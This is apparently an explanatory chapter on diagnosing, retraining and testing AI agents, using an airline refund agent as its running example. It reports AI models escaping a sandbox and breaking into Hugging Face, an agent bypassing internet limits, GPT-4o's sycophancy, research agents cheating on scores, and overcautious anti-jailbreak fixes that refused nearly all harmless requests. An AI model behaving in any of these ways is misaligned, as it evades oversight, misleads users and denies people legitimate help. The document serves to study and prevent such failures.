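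The airline should also measure c again after changing models. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that wrong programs passed the checker more often when they came from more capable models. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. Iyengar's planning method estimates these quantities from a small labelled trial, then chooses the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting.

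### Two changes to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues used their failure labels to redesign ChatDev, the simulated software company. In its traces, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered the requirements. Reviews could also be superficial. One chess program compiled and passed review but still had bugs because no agent had checked it against the rules of chess.

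The first redesign changed the prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it, and told reviewers to look for unusual cases specific to the task. The second made ChatDev repeat its stages, which it had previously gone through once. It stopped when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied all the review comments, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds. The paper's main text instead describes the second change as a check against the task's overall objective, so it's unclear exactly what produced the gain.

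The researchers tested both changes on 32 programming tasks, ranging from a body-mass calculator to a chess game. The success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the new prompts, a gain of three tasks, and to 40.6% with the new order of work, a gain of five. The paper reports no repeated runs for ChatDev. If its results varied as much as those of the unchanged agent in *ComponentBench*, about three of the 32 tasks would switch from failure to success without any redesign, and about three would switch the other way. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming tasks, the new prompts gained only about one task and the new order of work about three.

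A second case study in the same paper has a better design, with 200 mathematics exercises and six runs of each version. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt that asked for verification raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Dividing the work among a solver, a programmer and a verifier gave 85.5%, a gain that could easily be chance. With GPT-4o, both changes raised accuracy by more than four points, and both gains were statistically significant. Dividing the work therefore clearly helped GPT-4o but may not have helped GPT-4.

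### DiagGuard

Lu and colleagues sorted their agents' wrong diagnoses of cloud outages into three families, in which the agent never gathered the decisive evidence, misread it, or overrode it with unsupported reasoning. DiagGuard addresses these with two additions to the harness:

- The Grounder gives the agent an overview of the available data before its first query, so that it's less likely to overlook a whole type of evidence.
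- The Verifier makes the agent audit its own approach before it starts, and later has it compare its draft conclusion with the evidence it has gathered.

Both work through prompts and tools, so the agent is still checking itself. The researchers kept the rules fixed and tested them on two benchmarks they hadn't used to find the failure types. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 points in all 14 combinations of benchmark, agent framework and model. That consistency is good evidence that the additions help, although the combinations share incidents and models, so they aren't 14 independent tests.

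The sizes of the individual gains are less certain. Twelve of the combinations used the same 57 incidents, so a difference of 3.5 points between their results represents two incidents. The largest gain came from a framework that had found the right cause in only two of the 57, so it had plenty of room to improve. The median gain across these twelve was 10.5 points.

Lu and colleagues repeated one combination five times on the other benchmark, which has 400 incidents:

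| Version | Correct cause found | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 43.5% | $0.09 |
| With the Grounder | 48.0% | $0.10 |
| With the Verifier | 47.6% | $0.17 |
| With both | 52.5% | $0.16 |

The results varied by only about one point between runs, so the nine-point gain is unlikely to be luck. The Grounder achieved half of that gain for one extra cent per incident, so it is the obvious change to try first.

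The researchers also checked whether the targeted failure types became rarer. On the 57 incidents, the share of runs in which an agent abandoned a source of evidence after an error or an empty result fell from 15.1% to 4.7%. Misunderstanding what the data meant didn't become rarer (11.8% before, 13.6% after). DiagGuard apparently helps agents more with finding evidence than with interpreting it.

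### Questions when something is unclear

If a customer with two bookings writes "cancel my flight", the refund agent should ask which one. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to messages between agents. They examined 824 logs and sorted the errors in these messages into four types: corrupted information (36.8%), missing information (29.1%), unclear references (27.3%) and tasks given to an agent that lacked the skills for them (6.8%).

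AgentAsk places a small language model between the agents. For each message, this model decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. It learned first from examples produced by a stronger model, then from rewards for correct final answers and penalties for unnecessary questions.

Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four multi-agent systems and tested them on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The average gain was between 3.3 and 3.5 points. The abstract gives a figure of up to 4.69 points, but that matches the result when GPT-5 asked the questions. In a test on school mathematics, AgentAsk added 8% to the running time and about 5% to the cost, compared with 29% and 34% for GPT-5.

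When the researchers removed AgentAsk's penalty for repeated questions, accuracy on a programming benchmark fell by 2.2 points and the system became slower. AgentAsk appeared to settle 82.5% of missing-information problems with one question, but only 49.5% of those caused by a lack of skill. A problem counted as settled if AgentAsk judged that no further question was needed, which doesn't prove that the answer was right.

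### Restarting a run that drifts

*Capable but Unreliable* suggests restarting runs that stray from the usual way of doing a task. For each task, the paper lists the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, then measures how closely each run's tools match that list. Among runs by the same model on the same task, successful ones matched the list more closely. An unusual tool call also raised the probability that the next call would be unusual by 22.7 percentage points.

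The proposed monitor checks each run when it is three-quarters complete and restarts the third of runs with the poorest match. The paper estimates that this would raise the success rate of the restarted runs from 44.9% to 53.7%, a gain of 8.8 points. Nobody has run the monitor, and the estimate covers only the 22.5% of model-task pairs with mixed results. Restarting a third of the runs in that group would raise the success rate across the whole benchmark by about 0.7 points.

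Even that may be too high, because the calculation assumes that a restarted run will match the usual tools as well as successful runs do. But a restart is just a new attempt, and the average success rate in this group is about 49%. On that basis, restarted runs would gain closer to four or five points than nine.

A working monitor also couldn't identify when a run is three-quarters complete, because the run's total length isn't known in advance. Checking earlier wouldn't help much, since the difference between successful and failed runs was indistinguishable from chance at the halfway point. By the time of the check, the refund agent may already have paid the customer, so a restart would be safe only if the harness had held back irreversible actions.

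### Rules learned from failure reports

Engineers can't foresee every case a checker will have to judge. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to improve a guardrail, a model that permits or refuses an agent's actions, without retraining it. Another model turns reported mistakes into general written rules, and the guardrail receives the relevant ones when it judges a new case. If similar cases have different right answers, the system adds narrower rules. For example, colleagues can share information for routine coordination but may need clear authorization to share a client's insurance details.

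A rule based on one report could easily be wrong, so the system estimates its confidence in each general rule. If s later cases or reports support the rule and k contradict it, the system models the rule's accuracy as a Beta(1 + s, 1 + k) distribution and uses a low percentile of that distribution as the confidence. At the 5th percentile, a rule with one supporting case and no contradictions gets a confidence of 0.22, while a rule with 20 supporting cases and no contradictions gets 0.87. The guardrail receives only general rules whose confidence is above a set threshold.

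The researchers simulated a period of use on three benchmarks of privacy and harmful behaviour. They scored the guardrail with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to permitted and refused cases:

| Version | All reports correct | 20% of reports mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Original guardrail | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| LiSA without the confidence threshold | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

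The threshold made little difference when every report was correct, but it preserved most of the gain when some were wrong. The simulation supplied corrections both for actions the guardrail had wrongly refused and for ones it had wrongly permitted, but real customers seldom report mistakes in their favour, a bias that random mislabelling doesn't reproduce. Rules learned from an airline's complaints would therefore probably make the guardrail too generous, so the airline should add cases from a random sample.

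### When to hand over to a person

Cemri and colleagues suggest that agents should act only when their confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise pause to gather more information. They didn't test this. Its value depends on how well low confidence signals failure, and in the Princeton study it was a poor signal.

Handover works like a checker, so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose the 8% agent passes a clerk the fifth of requests it is least confident about. If confidence is no better than chance at separating failures from successes, those requests contain a fifth of the failures, and the failure rate of the rest stays at 8%. With the best separation score in the Princeton study, 0.75, those requests contain about half of the failures, and the failure rate of the rest falls to about 5%, assuming confidence follows bell curves of equal width for successes and failures. The clerk handles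 more requests than with the 90% checker, and the failure rate falls by much less.

An airline can combine confidence with more objective signals, such as a split vote, a blocked proposal or an unusually large refund. A person who sees an action before it takes effect still has to recognise any mistake in it. Canale and Soulis tested supervisor models on the same task, and one model did worse at it than at explaining failures afterwards.

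### OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models ran with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorized channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure.

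OpenAI's investigation found causes in both the models and the harness. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the company called the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers didn't intend. The behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites the company's technical report, OpenAI also missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

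Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the two months in which the behaviour developed, so their analysis can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of how it began.

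The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, combines several kinds of change:

- Limits: stricter network and access controls, and confinement of the programs that agents run.
- Checks: regular automated security tests, more monitoring and alerts, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning.
- Response by people: a central process for handling incidents.
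- Training: changes intended to make the models' aims match those of their developers.

Several layers make sense because the incident had several causes, and one layer may stop what another misses. According to the technical report, the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Those guardrails might have helped if OpenAI had also applied them to its internal research.

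The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The incident shows that at least one limit was still inadequate a month after the company published its plan. It doesn't show whether such escapes had become rarer, which would require knowing how many runs there were before and after the changes, and which changes were already in force.

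## Changing the model's training

Limits and checks can stop a bad action, but the model may well propose it again. Retraining is meant to change what the model proposes. It takes longer than editing a prompt and can make the model fail at tasks it used to handle, so engineers should first make sure the fault is in the model.

### When to retrain

The case for retraining is strong when a failure is systematic, recurs in different harnesses, and persists when the model has all the information it needs. Suppose the refund agent denies refunds on non-refundable tickets even when the airline cancelled the flight. It does so in nine runs out of ten, in two harnesses, with the correct rule at the top of its prompt. Another model in the same harness applies the rule correctly. The first model was probably trained on many examples in which "non-refundable" meant no refund, and one sentence in the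 prompt doesn't outweigh them.

An airline that rents its model has fewer options than the company that built it. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but only the provider can change the data and rewards used in the original training. Switching to the other model may therefore be cheaper.

### Tracing a failure to training

A good start is to look for groups of inputs on which the model fails unusually often. If the agent fails on 8% of all requests but on 12 of 40 that involve flights cancelled by the airline, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Small groups give weaker evidence. Three failures in a group of ten is also 30%, but about one group in 25 would do that badly by chance, and an analyst who checks hundreds of groups will find several. Testing a fresh sample from the suspicious group shows whether its high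 failure rate was chance. Abstractive red-teaming, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, automates this kind of search by looking for categories of user queries that reliably make a model depart from its intended character.

The next step is to find the training examples responsible. The influence of a training example z on a failed case x is the change in the model's error on x when engineers leave z out of the training data. Measuring this exactly means retraining the model for every example, which is far too expensive. A common approximation uses gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. If L(z) is the error on the example and L(x) is the error on the correct answer to the failed case, one training step of size η on z changes L(x) by about

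−η ∇L(z) · ∇L(x).

Training on z also reduces the error on x if the two gradients point in similar directions, but makes the failure more likely if they point in opposite directions. Engineers can rank the examples by this number and read the worst ones, which might be old customer-service transcripts that follow a policy the airline has since dropped.

The ranking only identifies examples that may have caused the failure, because it approximates one small step of a long training process. To test it, engineers can repeat the fine-tuning without those examples and compare the result with a version that omits the same number of random examples. The ranking also can't reveal missing data. If the training set contains no cancelled flights, somebody has to search for them to discover the gap.

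The reward may also cause the failure. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader or a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers can check for a faulty reward by scoring good and bad answers to the requests that failed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a common bias. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and a reward model trained on their ratings learns the same preference, so a plausible but made-up answer can score higher than one that admits ignorance.

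Combining rewards can create a fault that none of them would cause alone. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval makes up a share w of the total reward, the honest answer gets 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.2w. The flattering answer earns more once w exceeds 0.4. Two changes that each give approval a share of 0.25 would both look harmless in separate tests, but together they would raise its share to 0.5 and train the model to flatter.

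### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

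The update combined several changes, partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

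The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. A/B tests measure ratings, preferences and usage, so this one probably shared the reward's bias towards answers that please people. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it launched the update because users had liked it. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's written specification for its models already had an entire section against sycophancy.

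The release was complete on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised several changes to its testing:

- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process.
- Behavioural problems such as deception and hallucination could block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good.
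- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Volunteers would sometimes try a new version before its general release.

Willison (2025) compared the account to a good postmortem of a service outage. The account is unusually detailed, but it has weaker evidence for what caused the failure than for the failure itself. Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers, so something in the update was responsible. OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the thumbs-up reward to show that the reward was to blame, and its account includes no such experiment. The company calls its explanation an early assessment.

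The system prompt may also have caused the flattery. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain it. Running each version of the model with each prompt would separate the effects of the training from those of the prompt.

### From examples to rewards

Once engineers have a likely cause, the simplest remedy is to add training examples similar to the failures. For the cancelled flights, clerks would write correct decisions for the failed requests and for many variations with other dates, prices and wording. The set should include similar requests where denial is correct, such as a passenger who cancels a non-refundable ticket, or the model may learn to approve everything. It should also include ordinary tasks, so that the model retains its existing abilities.

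Corrected runs are better examples when the failure occurs partway through a task. Replay produces a bad and a good continuation from the same state. Engineers should first compare the correction with placebo reruns, or they may train the model on an action that succeeded by luck. They can then train on the good continuation alone, or on both with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss for a situation x, a preferred action y₊ and a rejected action y₋ is

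−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] ),

where π is the probability that the model under training gives to an action, π₀ is the original model's probability, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to departures from the original. The loss falls when the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on good examples alone never shows the model what to avoid.

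Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own solution. Engineers turn each failure into a family of tasks with a program that checks the result, have the model attempt each task many times, and reward the successes. This only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, a batch of 16 attempts will include a success only 15% of the time. When successes are too rare, engineers can begin with easier versions of the task or with corrected runs. The checking program also has to be accurate, because training will reinforce any wrong answer it accepts.

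If the reward is wrong, training on more tasks will only reinforce the fault. Engineers have to change the reward's weights, add a signal for the quality it neglects or replace the grader, and then train again. Before retraining, they can score old responses with the new reward to check that it prefers the right ones. This check won't reveal every problem, since the model may produce new kinds of response that score well for the wrong reasons.

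### Rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a faulty reward also explains why models state falsehoods with confidence. They begin with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. Kalai and colleagues use the model as a classifier on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

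error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (its misclassification rate) − (correction terms).

The correction terms are small if possible errors far outnumber valid answers and the model's probabilities match how often statements occur. The bound matters most for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear.

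Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contained a made-up detail.

Let p now be the model's probability of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better however small p is. The same holds during training if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

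Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. At t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper says 2.

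Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 right.

| Grading | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 70 | 76 |
| Target of 50% (penalty 1) | 70 | 52 |
| Target of 75% (penalty 3) | 70 | 4 |

An airline can derive the target by comparing the harm of a wrong refund decision with the benefit of a right one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the agent should decide only when it is at least 90% sure and pass other cases to a clerk.

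This argument shows what the grading rewards, but Kalai and colleagues don't train a model under the new scheme to see whether it hallucinates less. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets out two other explanations. One is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, a bias that new benchmark scores wouldn't remove. The other is a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model hallucinates on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer only a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can be true, because such a system avoids falsehoods by declining to answer most questions.

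A better incentive also helps only if the model's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. In the Princeton study, agents' confidence did a poor job of separating successes from failures. A model with this problem can meet a high target only by abstaining on many questions it would have answered correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) treats the loss of these correct answers as a constraint. Its method, ReFrain, adds the option of abstaining to a finished model and sets the threshold based on how many previously correct answers the model would give up on held-out images.

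### An automated search for training fixes

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train ten kinds of failure out of small open models. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, appears on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. An earlier system, described by Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) in *A3*, also used an agent to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

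The ten failures were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, concealing uncertainty, compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), obedience to instructions hidden in data (prompt injection), and exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and shared their results. They weren't allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

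| Test | What it measured | How the researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks | The target failure | The agents tried to raise the combined score |
| A held-out benchmark | The same failure in new scenarios or another setting | The agents never saw it |
| Petri, an auditing tool | The worst behaviour in conversations that another model invents | The researchers used it as a final test |
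| Three capability tests | Knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions | The researchers rejected methods that caused a clear drop |

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The combined score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

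Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. The other tests are more convincing. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the held-out score. The improvement persisted when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Petri, whose results the researchers had not used to choose the methods, detected less of the target behaviour in almost every comparison.

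The agents mostly refined published ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, while for power seeking 95% used preference methods, mostly DPO. Chen and colleagues then repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Training on good examples, with any data they could build | 4.5% |
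| Training on good examples, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Good examples plus a term tying the model to its original outputs | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Adding examples alone helped little, and the training method mattered more than the choice of data. These results come from one failure in one small model, so they may not apply to other failures or models.

The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

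In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 built training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set had about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had used Petri to choose its methods, so that score wasn't an independent test.

Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases in the paper's appendix, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although Anthropic says in its summary that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". Each drop was within its margin of error, and the check rejected a method only if the drop exceeded about 11 to 13 points. But if the methods had no real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of ten drops out of ten would be about 1 in 1,000. The tests shared prompts and some models, so the true chance is higher, but the loss is probably still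 real.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research may produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing failures that existing benchmarks can measure, but their method can't find failures that nobody has thought to test.

### Learning the examples or removing the fault

A model can stop failing on the cases its engineers studied and still have the underlying fault. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this by giving a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method taught the model to resist the form of attack in that benchmark, but not hidden instructions in general. It closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second one, and it made a third worse (−11.9%).

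They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams that each worked on a different benchmark. The typical agent on each team closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap, respectively, on its team's benchmark. On benchmarks that the winning methods hadn't targeted, the average change was close to zero for every team.

The experiment also showed that a model can score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing almost everything. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

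To tell the two outcomes apart, engineers need new tasks with the same cause but a different surface, along with similar tasks that call for the opposite decision. For the refund agent's mistake with cancelled flights, the results might look like this:

| Test | If training removed the fault | If the model learned the examples |
|---|---|---|
| The failed requests from training | Better | Better |
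| The same requests with new wording, dates and prices | Better | Perhaps better |
| Another exception to "non-refundable", such as a hotel that closes | Better | Little change |
| Passengers who cancel non-refundable tickets themselves | Still correct | Wrong approvals if the model learned to approve everything |

The third row is the most informative. Before choosing it, engineers should check that the original model fails there in the same way, because a hotel's policy may require knowledge that the model lacks for other reasons.

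Better scores on the training benchmarks can also stop bringing improvements elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tested for deception in four methods, spread from the bottom to the top of the ranking. On Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better, the original model scored 7.5. The lowest-ranked method raised the score to 8.1, the middle one lowered it to 5.4, and the top-ranked one lowered it to 5.7. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top brought no measurable benefit, although four methods are too few to establish a general pattern.

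### Counting newly broken tasks

The capability checks in that study compare averages, so when a method fixes some tasks and breaks others, the checks can miss the broken ones. Researchers call a newly broken task a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that go from right to wrong. Other researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives a higher rate.

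Suppose the refund agent fails on 160 of 2,000 tasks, and retraining fixes 60 of those failures but causes 30 new ones, so the agent now fails on 130. The negative flip rate is 1.5% of all tasks, or 1.6% of those that used to succeed. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a third measure, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. Here that share is 30/130, so 23% of the retrained agent's failures would be new to the airline's customers.

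In image classifiers, negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). The new categories can reduce the margin by which an old one wins, so a small shift in the model is enough to change the answer. But *ELODI* (2022) reports that flips also include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence. An update can also leave an answer correct but easier for an attacker to change, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls a robustness negative flip.

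Language-model updates can break a surprising number of tasks. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives the range across five updates, as a share of the answers the old model got right:

| Benchmark | Lowest negative flip rate | Highest negative flip rate |
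|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 10.1% | 14.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions in many subjects) | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.4% | 47.2% |

Average accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, for example, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 2.1 points. Of the 3,000 questions, 12.2% went from right to wrong and about 14.3% went from wrong to right.

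Some of these flips occurred because the old model had guessed correctly, not because the new one had lost a skill. On GPQA, the old models scored not far above the 25% expected from random guessing, so many of their correct answers were probably guesses that a new model would not necessarily repeat. The lower rates on school mathematics, where most of the models were already good, are a better guide to how often new models lose established skills.

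Sheng and Lu always took the model's most likely next token, which removes most of the variation between runs. Agents in real use vary more, as the repeated runs in *ComponentBench* showed, so an airline should also run the old version twice and subtract the flips between those two runs from the new version's flips.

### Keeping what already worked

The usual way to reduce negative flips is distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the old one's outputs as well as the correct answers. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, developed a selective version for companies that fine-tune a base model and have to repeat the work whenever the provider replaces it:

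1. Fine-tune the new base model on the company's task as usual.
2. Make a copy of the result and continue training it on the same examples.
3. For each token, check whether the copy's top prediction is correct. If so, train it to match the new model's probabilities.
4. If the prediction is wrong, train it to match the old model's probabilities instead.

The copy imitates the old model only where it would otherwise make a mistake. The method's best result was a 40% reduction in negative flips on a language-understanding test, in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Both models are now old.

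Imitating the old model can also preserve its mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues use selective distillation because, they note, standard distillation between finished models tends to reduce performance. Suppose distillation cuts the refund agent's newly broken tasks from 30 to 18, but also cuts the repaired ones from 60 to 45. Total failures would rise from 130 to 133. The airline might still prefer this version if its clerks already know how to handle the old failures. Echterhoff and colleagues even count it as an advantage if the new model repeats an old mistake instead of making a different one, because users have learned to expect the old one.

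Averaging several new models also reduces flips because their individual quirks partly cancel out, but the company then has to run all of them for every request. *ELODI* trains a single model to reproduce this effect, which moves the extra computation to training. Developers can also set a limit on negative flips and look for the most accurate model that stays within it, though a strict limit may rule out the most accurate model overall.

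Keeping the old model as a backup avoids retraining, but it requires a way to choose which requests to send to that model. Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips from the models' confidence and from differences between their outputs, and no signal worked best for every task and update. In three examples, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points in one, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. That gain amounted to about three of 164 programs, and Sheng and Lu had picked the signal after seeing the results.

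## Testing whether a change reduced failures

The most common mistake in testing a fix is to rerun the tasks that failed and count how many now succeed. If an engineer changes the refund agent and reruns the 160 tasks it failed, some will succeed even if the change did nothing.

### Why rerunning the failures misleads

Suppose a quarter of the 160 failures came from tasks on which the agent succeeds half the time. About 20 of those 40 will pass on a rerun even if the agent hasn't changed. An engineer who reruns the failures after making a change that has no effect would therefore count about 140 failures instead of 160 and wrongly conclude that the change removed one failure in eight.

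Rerunning only the failed tasks leaves out those that succeeded by luck. If 40 tasks with an even chance of failing failed the first time, about 40 similar ones succeeded, and roughly 20 of those would fail the second time. Rerunning all 2,000 tasks would therefore produce about 160 failures again. A group chosen for its bad results tends to do better the next time because those results were partly due to bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

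Many failed tasks can pass on a retry even when the agent hasn't changed. While collecting failures for their benchmark, Canale and Soulis had the same agents attempt 124 failed tasks twice more, and only 78 failed again at least once. A prompt edit made before those attempts would have appeared to fix more than a third of the failures, even if it had no effect.

Placebo reruns correct for this, but they can't reveal tasks that the change broke, because those tasks succeeded before and so aren't rerun. The engineer should draw a fresh random sample from the operational profile and run both versions on every task in it. It helps to alternate between the versions, so that a server fault during the test affects both equally. The old failures are still useful for a quick check. If the new version fails nearly all the systematic ones, the change hasn't worked and a larger test is unnecessary.

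### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose the engineer runs both versions on 2,000 fresh tasks with these results:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 1,828 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 32 | 128 |

The old version fails on 160 tasks and the new one on 140. The 1,956 tasks with the same result in both versions don't show which version is better. If b is the number of repaired tasks, c the number of newly broken ones and n the total, the failure rate fell by (b − c)/n, which here is one percentage point.

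If the change made no real difference, a task whose result changed was as likely to go one way as the other. The number of repaired tasks would then behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a coin, with a mean of (b + c)/2 and a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. Dividing the distance between b and its mean by the standard deviation gives

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

This is McNemar's test, from 1947. Chance alone produces a z beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time, and most researchers call a result past that point statistically significant. Here z is 20/√44, or about 3.0. The p-value is the probability that a change with no effect would produce a difference at least this large, which here is about 0.3%.

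Comparing only the totals, 160 and 140, would give a p-value of 0.23 for the same runs. That calculation treats the results as if they came from two separate sets of tasks, one of which might have been easier. Running both versions on the same tasks removes this uncertainty.

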